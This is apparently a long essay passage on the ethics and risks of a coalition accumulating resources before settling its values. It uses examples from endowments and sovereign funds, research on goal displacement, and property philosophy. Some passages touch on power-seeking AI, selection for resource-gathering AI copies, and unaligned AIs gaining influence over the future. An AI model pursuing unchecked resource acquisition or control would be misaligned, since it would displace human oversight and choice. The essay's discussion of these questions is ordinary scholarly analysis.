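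The Alaska Permanent Fund's annual dividend gave residents a reason to defend the fund, but they defended the dividend too. Alaska has no state income tax, and when oil revenue collapsed in the mid-2010s, the legislature spent most of the roughly $16 billion the state held in other savings accounts. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Under a 2018 law, the state can draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year. Legislators now argue every spring over how to divide that money between the dividend and the state budget.

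Alaska's constitution bars the state from spending the Permanent Fund's principal, and this protection has worked. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, while the money outside it has mostly been spent. But the fund's trustees have warned that a few bad years could empty the earnings account, the only part the state can draw on, while the state still held tens of billions it couldn't spend.

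Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, had no effective restriction on withdrawals from its savings and no spending rule that held. After independence in 1968, it earned a fortune from mining phosphate for fertilizer and put part of it in a trust for when the phosphate ran out. The trust held more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its managers bought hotels and office towers abroad, and Nauru also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The government borrowed against the trust's properties to cover its deficits. In 2004 creditors took control of the remaining assets in Australia, including Nauru House, a Melbourne skyscraper.

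Nauru's own government pledged the assets of its earlier fund, and lenders collected them without any invasion or change to the constitution. In 2015 Nauru began a new fund with foreign governments among the contributors. Those governments share control of it, and Nauru can't draw on it for about two decades. Nauru gave up some independence so that its politicians can't pledge the fund to lenders.

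### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a purpose about as broad as Franklin's or Goff's, but far more wealth. This nonprofit controls OpenAI, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also got the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

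The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, with no fixed timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the stake's value at the reorganization. It has put off nearly all decisions about how to use the rest.

Almost everything the OpenAI Foundation owns is in one company, OpenAI. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's value raises or lowers the value of a 26% stake by $26 billion. The percentage also shrinks whenever the company sells new shares that the foundation doesn't buy. The foundation could reduce the risk by selling shares, but a large sale could lower the price and would weaken its position in the company.

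The foundation also appoints the company's directors, and this power may help its mission more than the money does. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, but slowing the company down makes the foundation poorer. Most members of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganization, so most of the people deciding how much caution humanity needs also had a duty to run the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the charity, made commitments on safety and governance a condition of allowing the reorganization. They can go to court if the foundation abandons its mission, but they are much less likely to intervene if it pursues the mission badly.

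### Comparing the holders

| Holder | Who may redefine the purpose | What limits withdrawals | Who can seize the assets | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's funds | Courts during the term; cities and states at the end | Fixed dates, enforced by judges | Courts and legislatures; heirs tried | About four fifths of the forecast sum |
| Cleveland Foundation | Its own board, if a donor's purpose becomes obsolete | Charity law and donors' terms | Courts, or a change in the law | Some donors' original wishes |
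| Norway | A majority in parliament | A political guideline of 3% a year | Foreign states where it invests | No lasting loss of capital; its ethical rules, for a time |
| Alaska | Voters for the principal; legislators for the earnings | Constitution; 5% yearly draw | The US government or courts, in an extreme case | Most of its other savings |
| Nauru's first fund | The government | Very little in practice | Creditors, who did | Nearly everything |
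| OpenAI Foundation | Its board, within its charitable mission | Shares that are hard to sell in bulk | Courts; attorneys general can sue | Part of its claim on the company's profits |

The last entry is debatable. Before 2025 OpenAI capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit foundation. The foundation gave up that claim in exchange for an ordinary shareholding, which was a good trade unless OpenAI becomes worth many trillions of dollars.

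Seizure is also a realistic risk for Norway's fund, because it invests only abroad and governments do freeze foreign assets. Western countries immobilized about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Norway has better relations with the countries it invests in, but a fund meant to last for centuries will have to survive periods when some of those relations are hostile.

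### Holding for several centuries

Only Franklin's two funds in this table lasted 200 years, and he meant them to end then. Counting 200 years for each of them, 112 for Cleveland, 49 for Alaska, 30 for Norway and 36 for Nauru gives one nearly total loss in 627 years, a crude risk estimate of about 0.16% a year. At that rate, the expected retained share falls below the main example's 56% after about 370 years, and a fund has only a 20% chance of lasting a thousand. One more loss in the sample would halve the 370 years. The real risk is probably higher, because these funds are well known partly because most of them survived.

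Older history supports the pessimistic reading. Between 1536 and 1541, Henry VIII closed around 800 religious houses and took their property. Some English monasteries had held land since before the Norman Conquest. Their endowments had survived wars, plagues and bad abbots, but they all depended on the same king to let them keep their property.

A coalition can reduce its risk of losing everything by splitting its assets among countries whose governments are unlikely to turn on it together. If ten funds each had an independent 80% chance of failing within a thousand years, the chance of losing all ten would be about 11%. Splitting the assets would not reduce the average loss, though, so the coalition's expected share would shrink just as fast.

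The slower losses may matter more. Boston's fund was never robbed, and its managers were fairly careful, yet even if the first payout had stayed invested, the fund would have fallen behind the US economy by about 1% a year. At that rate, a fund's share of the economy drops below 56% of its starting level in about 59 years, long before seizure becomes the main worry. A coalition that expects to reflect for centuries would need to match the economy's growth throughout that time, after fees, lawsuits and spending on the present.

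## Keeping accumulation from becoming the goal

A fund could grow as fast as the economy for centuries and still be useless to the coalition that set it up, if the people running it came to care only about its size. Sociologists use the term *goal displacement* for cases where an organization starts to treat its means, such as accumulating money, as its end.

If the managers make growth their goal, it becomes less likely that anyone will use the assets well, even though the coalition's retained share doesn't fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the managers permanently make growth their goal. In the opening section's main example, after about 58 years this risk cancels the whole benefit of reflecting, even if the coalition hasn't lost any of its share.

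### How means turn into ends

In *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties, the sociologist Robert Michels described one way accumulation can become the goal. A large party needs full-time officials, who learn skills that ordinary members lack, control the party's newspapers and funds, and depend on the party for their living. A general strike might advance socialism, but it might also lead the government to ban the party and seize its money, so the officials advise against it. In 1914 the German Social Democrats, who had about a million members and had campaigned against war for years, voted in parliament to fund Germany's war effort. They probably did so partly to protect the party, though many of them also feared a Russian invasion.

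In a 1940 essay, Robert Merton described how following rules can also become a goal in itself. An organization needs predictable staff, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with promotions and pensions. The staff become attached to the rules and follow them even in cases the rules were never meant for. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. Officials refused him US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

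Georg Simmel's *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) is more worrying for a deferring coalition. Money has no purpose of its own, which is why it suits people who haven't chosen one. Simmel thought this also made it the means most likely to become an end. His miser enjoys the power that money gives him and would lose it by spending, since money used to buy one thing can't buy another. A coalition that has protected its options for a century may be reluctant to use them for the same reason.

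Max Weber argued that a habit of accumulating can outlive the reason for it. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), he described Calvinists who worked hard, took success as a sign of salvation and disapproved of luxury, so they reinvested their profits. Later generations kept the habit after they had lost the belief. Weber's main illustration of the attitude was Benjamin Franklin's advice that time is money, but Franklin is a poor example, because he retired from business at 42 and left money to two cities. Historians still dispute how much Calvinism had to do with capitalism.

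Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked the problem to vague aims. A club that exists to improve community life can't easily tell whether it has succeeded, but it can count its members and its money. A deferring coalition has an even vaguer aim, because it has deliberately left its purpose open. Students can complain when a university neglects teaching, but nobody can complain that the coalition has failed to serve values it hasn't chosen. Its managers can always say it is too early to stop accumulating and choose, and for a long time they will be right.

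Accumulation doesn't inevitably become the goal. In *Avoiding bureaucratization and mission drift in associations*, Rothschild, Chen and colleagues review research on nonprofits that have avoided both bureaucracy and rule by a few leaders, often by giving every member a say. But many of these are local associations, and a coalition with a large share of the world's wealth can't run itself the same way.

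### What the polio foundation did next

In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, whose mission was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio (quoted in SSIR's *Marching to a Different Mission*). Thousands of volunteers raised money for it, some of which paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955 it could announce that the vaccine worked. According to an oral history at Columbia University, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, was already naming mental health as a possible next cause that day. In 1958 the foundation settled on birth defects and arthritis, and promised to keep caring for polio patients. It is now the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

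David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, before it announced the new programme. He thought that an organization that achieves its goal can take up another and remain useful. Michels might have answered that the foundation wanted to survive and looked for a reason to continue. Both could be true, but the foundation had already done what it promised, and its leaders then had to persuade the public to pay for something new, which a coalition living on its investments would not have to do.

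### Why universities save

Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, asked why rich universities keep so much money in reserve. Trustees often justify it as fairness to future students, but Hansmann argued that those students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from a poorer group to help a richer one. He found better reasons to save, such as surviving bad years, protecting academic freedom and passing on values, but doubted that these were why universities actually saved.

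Hansmann suspected that the trustees' own outlook had a lot to do with why universities accumulate large endowments. Most trustees come from business and find it hard to judge teaching or research, but the size of the endowment is "a tangible and easily measured thing". They also expect blame if the university runs out of money, while others will get the credit if it does well academically. Hansmann noticed the same caution at large American foundations. Few founders had forbidden spending the capital, but most foundations behaved as if they had. These foundations had already received the only gift they would ever get, so they couldn't have been saving to impress donors.

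His figures for Yale from 1920 to 1985 are less clear-cut. Yale put more into its endowment than it took out in 26 of those 66 years, and its net withdrawals exceeded 4.5%, Yale's estimate of the long-run return, only once. But the endowment grew about 12-fold after inflation while the yearly budget grew about 31-fold, so despite this saving, Yale had far fewer years of spending in reserve in 1985 than in 1920.

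*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea more carefully, with data on about 200 American research universities. Most have a written rule, such as paying out 5% of the endowment's average value over the past three years. If that average is $90 million, the payout is $4.5 million. If the endowment then loses 10% during the year, the rule still gives $4.5 million, because it uses only past values. But in the data, a 10% loss was associated with payouts about 8% lower, or roughly $4.1 million in this example. A 10% gain made no clear difference.

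When an endowment lost an amount equal to 10% of the university's budget, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors fell by about 3% that year and another 6% the next, compared with similar universities, but the number of administrators didn't fall.

Brown and colleagues also compared each endowment with its value when the current president took office. Universities whose endowments were within 10% of that value cut payouts after losses. At other universities, the researchers found no significant link between losses and payout rates. Legal limits on spending didn't explain the pattern.

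A charitable reading is that universities cut spending in a crash so that they can buy shares cheaply. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* reports research showing that endowments tend to buy after crises, and a coalition trying to keep its share might sensibly do the same. But a president's hiring date has nothing to do with how cheap shares are. It matters to a president who doesn't want the endowment to shrink during their tenure, which makes this the best evidence of goal displacement I know of in a large group of institutions.

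An institution that hoards money can also lose it. Hansmann mentions the Buddhist monasteries of Tang China, whose wealth the state seized in 845, partly because people thought it excessive for the services the monks provided. Tait wrote *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (2025) while Congress was considering raising the tax on some American universities' endowment income from 1.4% to as much as 21%. The law Congress passed that summer set the top rate at 8%.

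### Foundations and donor-advised funds

American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments each year, and lets them count reasonable administrative costs toward that amount. In surveys, the typical payout rate is generally between 5% and 7%. Many foundations treat the legal minimum as their target.

A *donor-advised fund* is closer to what a deferring coalition wants. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no deadline and no legal minimum. According to the National Philanthropic Trust, which collects figures from the sponsors, these funds took in about $59 billion in 2023 and paid out about $55 billion, roughly 24% of what they held at the start of the year.

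People who give through donor-advised funds have the most freedom to wait, yet they pay out several times as fast as foundations. Michels suggests this may be because a donor-advised fund has no staff of its own whose jobs depend on its survival. But the two groups also differed from the start, since founders often mean a foundation to last forever, while many people open a donor-advised fund to handle a few years' giving.

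The average also hides differences between funds. A study of community foundations in Michigan found that about a third of their donor-advised funds made no grants in 2020. Some of those donors were saving for one large gift, and others had perhaps stopped thinking about the money. An outsider can't tell which donors are which, and the same would be true of a coalition that puts off deciding its values.

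### Selection for accumulators

A coalition can drift toward accumulation through its promotions, even if nobody's motives change. Suppose 10% of its junior managers care about growth for its own sake. They work longer hours and argue against every withdrawal, so they get better results and are twice as likely to be promoted at each step. After three promotions they make up 47% of the senior managers. If the coalition uses AI systems to gather resources and makes more copies of the most profitable ones, it will select for the same trait much faster.

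Selection also works between organizations. Foundations that hoard outlast those that spend everything, so a century later they are the ones left for others to imitate. Hansmann thought younger universities might have adopted large endowments simply because the famous old ones had them.

The gradual pressure toward locust-like values that Carlsmith described is the same process on a larger scale. The coalition can copy the accumulators for a while only if it makes sure its successors will still want to spend. It has to check each new manager, heir or AI system, whereas a rival content with any powerful successor can skip the checks. If checking lowers the coalition's annual growth by one percentage point, and it starts with half of all influence, its share falls below 56% of its starting level, the threshold in the main example, in about 94 years.

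If checking always takes some effort, this pressure may continue after technology matures. Some colonies that broke away from their founding countries became far more powerful than anything a more careful country would have allowed. But a group that picks successors unlike itself soon has few descendants that resemble it, which creates pressure the other way. The balance probably depends on how much territory or technology is still unclaimed, because careless expansion gains more than careful expansion when there is plenty left to take. A single dominant power could also end the competition among its members, though it would then need some other way to keep itself from decaying.

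### Safeguards and what they cost

The coalition could adopt a minimum payout like the one for foundations. At a 5% payout and a 6% return, a coalition that starts with half of all influence falls below the 56% threshold in about 19 years if its rival reinvests everything. That is too fast for a plan meant to last a century. With a minimum of half a percent, the coalition would take about 190 years to fall that far, and it would still get regular practice at choosing a use for money, spending it and checking what happened. The budget for present needs could serve this purpose. A minimum could also backfire. Hansmann warned that universities forced to save less might spend the money on useless buildings.

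A ceiling on spending also carries risks. Most US states have adopted a model law that lets them presume it imprudent to spend more than 7% of an endowment in a year. According to *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015), a 7% limit harms universities that value their own projects, because it stops them from using the endowment fully in a bad year. A coalition with a strict ceiling might likewise be unable to spend when its reflection gave it a reason to.

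A closing date is the strongest protection against permanent hoarding. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, required the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South and closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died. In May 2025 the Gates Foundation announced it would spend more than $200 billion over the next two decades and close at the end of 2045, much earlier than it had planned.

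Rosenwald and Gates knew roughly what they wanted to achieve, but a deferring coalition doesn't know when it will finish thinking. If a 50-year limit cut its chance of being right from 90% to 70%, it would need to retain 71% of its share instead of 56%. Rivals who know the date can also prepare for it. The coalition might instead close the organization that manages the assets every 30 years and hand them to a new one with new staff. That would break up careers and habits without forcing a decision about values, but each handover would lose experience and give a rival a chance to interfere.

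The coalition could also separate the people who gather resources from those who decide how to use them. Most American universities don't. Brown and colleagues report that the president sits on the investment committee at more than two thirds of endowments, and cite evidence that presidents' pay depends partly on the endowment's size. The coalition could pay its deciders a fixed salary, limit their terms and bar them from later jobs in the investment office. The deciders would still depend on the investment managers to tell them what they could afford, and managers who dislike spending can make any withdrawal look dangerous. The deciders would therefore need their own auditors, which would cost money and create another office whose staff want to keep it open.

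Finally, the coalition can schedule reviews at which it has to justify waiting. Since waiting is worthwhile only if the coalition learns something, it could report at each review what it has learned since the last one and what it still hopes to find out. If two reviews in a row turn up nothing new, an outside group could be allowed to order part of the fund spent on the best option found so far. Merton's point applies here too, because people who hold a review every ten years can come to treat it as a formality. The rivals that the coalition is trying to keep out would also try to influence an outside group with real power over the money.

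### Warning signs

Members can watch for goal displacement without having to guess at anyone's motives. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending drops below the written rule after losses but never rises above it after gains | Compare payouts with the rule over ten years or more | Managers expect worse losses to come |
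| The amount that would be "enough" keeps rising | Keep dated copies of every target | Rivals grew faster than anyone expected |
| Spending on investment staff grows while spending on moral reflection doesn't | Read the yearly accounts | Thinking is cheap |
| Leaders' pay or reputation depends on the size of the fund | Read their contracts and annual reports | Good investors are hard to hire |
| Members who joined because of the purpose are leaving | Ask them why | They lost a fair argument about values |
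| Deciders can't name a discovery that would make them start spending | Ask each of them separately, in writing | Reflection has only just begun |

A little evidence supports treating members' departures as a sign of goal displacement. In *Voluntary Associations*, Huffman (1976) surveyed members of a Dallas charity to test Sills's suggestion that bureaucracy, rule by a minority and goal displacement went with people leaving. Her results supported him, but they are weak evidence because they come from a master's thesis about one association.

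The coalition should decide at the start how many of these signs will trigger an outside investigation, because once the signs appear, the people whose careers depend on the fund will explain them away.

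## Is large-scale gathering already a moral choice?

A coalition could prevent goal displacement completely and still face an objection to the gathering itself. The objection is that anyone who acquires resources on a large scale before deciding on their values has already acted on some values. It has three steps:

1. Large-scale acquisition changes who owns things, what exists, which outlooks prosper and what the owners are like.
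2. Some values would welcome those changes and others would condemn them, and many of the changes are permanent.
3. So a coalition that gathers has sided with the values that welcome them, whatever it decides later.

This shows that the coalition can't justify gathering by saying "we haven't decided yet," but not that gathering is wrong. The coalition needs another justification, and how hard that is to find depends on which kind of change the objector has in mind.

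### Taking from others

Someone who claims a field that nobody owns takes away everyone else's chance to use it and, unlike a buyer, pays no one. In Book II of *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people own their labour, so they come to own whatever natural things they mix it with. He said this holds "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others", a condition philosophers call *Locke's proviso*.

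Locke argued that people may take what they need from the earth without everyone else's consent. If they needed universal consent, they would never get it, and morality would require them to starve in the midst of plenty (Liberty Fund 2013, *Liberty Matters* discussion series). This is a convincing argument about food, but nobody will starve if a coalition leaves a distant galaxy alone. The argument therefore doesn't show that people may take as much as they can without asking everyone.

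The proviso is also very hard to satisfy when there is a fixed amount to take, a problem Robert Nozick discussed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose eleven families want ten valleys. The tenth family can't take the last valley, because that would leave nothing for the eleventh. But then the ninth family's claim leaves the tenth with no valley it may take, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, including the first. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, that an owner mustn't leave others worse off than if the thing had stayed free for everyone to use. A coalition could easily meet that condition when claiming a star nobody else would have reached, and would then keep the whole gain because it arrived first.

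In *How to Make the Future Better*, a Forethought essay, MacAskill warns that countries or companies may divide up space by "seizers keepers". He asks whether future people and digital people should get shares, how many star systems should become nature reserves, and what to do for people who don't want distant stars, but he has no good answers. A coalition that copies a rival by seizing stars answers these questions for the stars it takes, unless it holds them for others until somebody works out a fair division.

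If AI systems have interests that matter, a coalition that uses them to gather resources is also taking unpaid labour from beings who never agreed to provide it. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to demand rights, so their silence wouldn't count as consent.

This form of the objection is weak against buying from willing sellers at a fair price, but much stronger against claiming unowned resources or profiting from workers who can't refuse.

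### Destroying what some values would protect

Locke also thought that someone who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. That is true if all that matters is what the land produces. But a person who hunts across the land, or values it because it is wild, has lost ten acres. English colonists in America used similar reasoning to treat hunting grounds as unused, so even whether something counts as unused can depend on the values of the person deciding.

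In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills of Dakota, which the United States had promised to the Sioux by treaty six years earlier. The treaty required three quarters of the adult men to approve any sale. Only about a tenth did, but Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award that came to about $105 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills, which are sacred to them, and the unclaimed sum has since grown to well over a billion dollars. Gold can be used for almost any purpose, but the decision to mine it in the Black Hills was also a decision not to preserve them as a sacred place.

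A coalition that copies its rivals can do the same kind of damage without losing any of its share. Suppose a coalition and a rival each own 50 wild valleys, and the rival mines all of its own. If the coalition does the same, it still has half of all mines, so its retained share is 100%. But no wild land is left if it later concludes that wild land matters most. If it instead leaves 10 of its valleys wild, it has 40 of the 90 mines and its retained share is 89%. Leaving 20 wild reduces that to 75%. Both figures are above the 56% threshold in the opening section's main example.

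Copying therefore preserves the coalition's fraction of the total, but what makes up the total can still change. The coalition can deal with much of this by paying for reserves, but a reserve can't protect restraint itself, which some religious and moral traditions value. As with the ascetic in the section on measuring influence, giving the resources away later wouldn't undo having pursued them.

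### Favouring values that always want more

Suppose a coalition is torn between two outlooks. Under the modest one, the goal is for people to live well on Earth, which takes few resources. Under the expansive one, the goal is to have as many flourishing lives as possible, so more resources always help. Competing hard would raise the coalition's share of influence from 10% to 50%, but it would destroy a fifth of what matters under the modest outlook, perhaps because people would work all the time.

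| | Modest outlook | Expansive outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Don't compete | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Compete | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the coalition weights these scores by its confidence in each outlook, it will compete unless it is more than two thirds confident in the modest one. At 60% confidence in the modest outlook, competing scores 0.68 and not competing scores 0.64. The coalition then acts against the outlook it thinks more likely to be right, because competing gains more under the expansive outlook than it loses under the modest one. A different way of comparing the two outlooks' scales could reverse the result, but choosing how to compare them is itself a moral decision.

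Spending may also favour expansive values, since the very rich spend mostly on wants that keep growing with their wealth. So far, the very rich haven't been especially generous. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year.

The modest outlook needs few resources, and Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to views like this. In the example, the coalition could set aside land for people who want a quiet life and excuse them from competing. It would give up some of their labour, but the loss of a fifth of what the modest outlook cares about would no longer apply to everyone. This form of the objection shows that gathering does favour some values, though a small concession can remove much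 of the bias.

### Changing the people who will decide

A coalition plans to gather power first and reflect afterwards, so it matters whether holding power makes people worse at moral reflection. The evidence that it does is weaker than its reputation suggests, although psychologists have often reported the effect.

In an experiment David Kipnis published in 1972, students supervised workers who, unknown to the students, didn't exist. Students who could change the workers' pay or fire them tried to influence them more often, thought less of their work and were less interested in meeting them. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just remembered having power over someone were worse at taking another person's point of view. But in a 2016 project called *Many Labs 3*, about twenty university labs repeated one of their experiments with a far larger sample and found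 no effect.

A 2010 paper reported that people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly and also cheated more. Investigators later found that Diederik Stapel, one of its three authors, had made up data in dozens of other papers.

Studies of wealth have had similarly mixed results. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Another team repeated the traffic studies in 2023 and didn't find the difference. In a Dutch field experiment published in 2021, James Andreoni and colleagues delivered envelopes containing money to the wrong homes. Rich households returned them more often than poor ones did.

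The best support for the worry comes from *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues. They gave some of their 478 participants control over real payments to themselves and their followers. These leaders more often took extra money at the group's expense when they had more followers or more ways to divide the money. In a second experiment, with 240 people, more honest participants took less at first, but their honesty didn't stop them from taking more as the game went on.

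The evidence suggests that people with power take more when they can, which is already a problem. The evidence that power damages their moral judgement is much weaker, and a laboratory game can't show how controlling a fortune for fifty years would affect someone.

A coalition might also change its mind because it profits from an arrangement. In the 1780s many Virginian slaveholders described slavery as an evil. By 1837, when cotton had made slavery far more profitable, John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that it was "a positive good". Historians give other causes too, including fear of revolt and anger at abolitionists. MacAskill warns that people who benefit from owning digital minds may similarly get used to it and refuse to change.

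Even a moderate effect of power on values would matter. If holding more power lowers a coalition's chance of reaching the right values from 90% to 80%, keeping its whole share is no better than keeping 89% of it with the chance still at 90%. Having different people gather resources and decide values helps with corruption, but less with self-interest, because the deciders still benefit from what the gatherers bring in.

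### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Liberal philosophers have had to answer a similar objection about the state, which is supposed not to take sides between different ideas of a good life. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. A state is neutral in its *aims* if it doesn't design its institutions to favour any particular outlook, and neutral in its *effects* if its institutions don't change which outlooks gain or lose followers.

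Rawls thought a just state could have neutral aims, at least towards outlooks that accept its basic principles, but could not have neutral effects. For example, a school that teaches children their legal rights may make it harder for a strict sect to keep its members, even if nobody at the school objects to the sect.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz doubted that a state should try to be neutral and showed how hard neutrality is to define. Suppose two countries are at war and you normally sell food to one of them. Continuing to sell helps that country fight, and stopping hurts it. Which choice is neutral depends on whether you compare it with how things were before the war or with a world in which you had never traded.

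A deferring coalition can claim neutral aims if it is gathering resources for whatever it later decides to value. It can test this by asking whether it would have bought the same assets if its present moral hunches had been different. It can't claim neutral effects. Even if copying works and the coalition owns about the same share of resources as it would have without competition, the values people hold and the things they care about can still gain or lose.

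Even the coalition's aims are only partly neutral. It has not decided what the future should contain, but it has decided that it should have a large say, which conflicts with the view that no group should have so much control. A neutral aim also excuses less in a coalition than in a state. A state's citizens need some common rules, and in a democracy they can vote to change them, but the coalition is unelected.

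### What the coalition can say in reply

The coalition can answer that refusing to gather isn't neutral either. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano noted that when people opt out of competing, unaligned AIs make up a larger share of those who influence the future. If the coalition leaves ten wild valleys alone and its rival mines six of them, refusing has saved four valleys, and the rival is richer. This gives the coalition a good reason to take some things it would rather leave alone. It doesn't excuse mining the four valleys the rival would have left alone, and people with a rule against destroying wild land won't accept it as an excuse for mining the other six.

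The coalition could also promise to gather only what it needs for defence. Suppose a defender can hold out against an attacker with three times its resources. A coalition with 25% of all resources would then be safe even if everyone else combined against it. But if it started with 50%, it would have kept only half its share, below the 56% threshold. It could therefore be safe and still have lost too much for waiting to be worthwhile. Rivals may also see its preparations as a threat and gather more themselves, which would raise the amount it needs.

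The coalition could also ban irreversible acts, including irreversible ways of gathering resources. Members could rent land, buy shares and train staff, but they could not drain a wetland, even when a rival is draining one. The valley example gives a rough idea of what the coalition would give up. The ban works best if the coalition writes it before anyone finds a valuable resource that can only be gathered irreversibly.

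Finally, the coalition could share what it gains by paying the people it displaces or reserving part of every claim for those who couldn't make one. This is a good remedy for losses that money can replace. But the Sioux have refused payment for the Black Hills since 1980, so the coalition should find out whether people would accept payment before it takes what they have.

### Should anyone seek power for themselves?

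In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly reject the idea that you should get as much power as possible if the future will be good only when it matches your values almost exactly and nobody else is likely to arrive at them. They do so by comparing two situations.

Even after careful reflection, almost nobody would agree on what is best. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power, and by your standards the future will be a hundred-millionth as good as if you controlled everything. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, the future becomes a millionth as good, so you have gained only about one part in a million of the value of full control.

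**Many converge.** In this scenario, a fair fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would come to agree. Suppose civilization has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of what it could. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 10%, also one part in a million of what civilization could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that someone who devoted their life to raising that chance could do better than this without seeking power.

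Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, though people often imagine this third situation. If the best futures are a very small target, a shared human background won't lead everyone to it. Better arguments or something in the nature of good experiences might, but those should also persuade other thinking beings.

Their arithmetic fits an individual with a billionth of the world's power better than a coalition with half. If nobody's values converge, raising the coalition's final share from 30% to 40% gains it a tenth of everything by its own standards, which is a very strong reason to compete. But if many people's values would converge, the coalition loses little when influence goes to others who will also reflect. It still has good reason to compete with rivals that will never reconsider their goals, but much less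 reason to compete with other thoughtful groups.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* includes an argument that might tempt a coalition to seek sole control. Suppose a great future requires right answers to two separate questions. If two independent groups each answer one, and each has a 50% chance of being right, both answers are right 25% of the time. A single ruler who has a 40% chance of getting both right, and otherwise gets both wrong, is less likely to get each question right but more likely to get both right.

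MacAskill gives several reasons not to conclude that you should be that ruler. Other people will help with things they want and resist losing what they have. If you didn't know which group you would belong to, you would want to increase the total rather than one group's share. You may also use power less nobly than you now expect, and you may be bad at recognizing who would use it well.

He doesn't think these reasons are conclusive, and he doesn't object to all influence. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners spent decades building influence. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public, and he favors institutions that spread power widely. Even a coalition without settled views, which can't argue for a doctrine, can argue for such institutions.

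### The wish to control the future

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), Carlsmith discusses the motive behind large-scale gathering, using the Chinese contrast between *yang*, which is active and controlling, and *yin*, which receives and lets go. He argues that people who distrust nature and competition can easily come to want control over everything. His example is Scott Alexander, who argues in *Meditations on Moloch* that competition will gradually destroy everything humans value unless somebody installs "a Gardener over the entire universe". Alexander admits that perfect coordination by a central authority risks producing another Stalin.

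Carlsmith shares much of the fear of power-seeking AI, but he notices that some people who condemn such an AI for relentlessly wanting every resource also believe that any sufficiently intelligent agent will want the same. These people want the galaxies for good purposes of their own, so their real objection is to which agent gets the resources.

Most of us assume it is bad news when someone seeks power, even if they say they mean well. Carlsmith thinks there are good reasons for this suspicion, because many people want power for its own sake and history is full of oppressors who rationalized what they did. He also suggests, less flatteringly, that we dislike power when it isn't ours. But he doesn't conclude that we should avoid power altogether, because people have also used it to cure diseases and defeat the Nazis. He distinguishes someone who would accept power if it came without ethical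 problems from someone who is trying to become a dictator.

Carlsmith imagines a future in which anyone can become as wise and well informed as Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln's wisdom would then give you no reason to let him rule, and you would probably trust your own heart over his. A deferring coalition can't appeal to its own heart in this way, because it hasn't decided what it values. It can claim only that it will reflect better than others would. If another group would reflect equally well, the coalition has no moral reason to want that group's share of resources for itself.

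In another essay in the same series, Carlsmith points out that our values include pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards people with different values. A coalition that holds back from taking control because of these values is already acting on them, so it shouldn't treat its reluctance only as a handicap.

### Telling the two kinds of acquisition apart

Every large acquisition rules out some later choices, but some rule out far fewer than others. Before making one, a coalition can ask six questions about it.

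| Question | Keeps questions open | Answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Could the coalition give it back in much the same condition? | Buying shares in a mining company's competitor-free index fund | Mining a sacred hill |
| Did the people who lost something agree? | Paying a willing seller | Claiming stars before others can reach them |
| Would the coalition stop if its rivals did? | Building defences and offering to dismantle them under inspection | Setting a growth target with no upper limit |
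| Can modest values still get what they want? | Setting land aside and letting people opt out | Making everyone join the race |
| Can outsiders check the people in charge and remove them? | Submitting to courts and independent auditors | Letting leaders choose their own successors |
| Would the coalition accept the same behaviour from another undecided group? | Following a rule that it has offered to others | Claiming an exception because it means well |

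The questions about giving things back and about consent deserve the most weight, because later generosity may not make up for failing them. A coalition that can't pass them might still go ahead if a rival would otherwise do something worse, but it should admit that it is making a moral decision and give its reasons.

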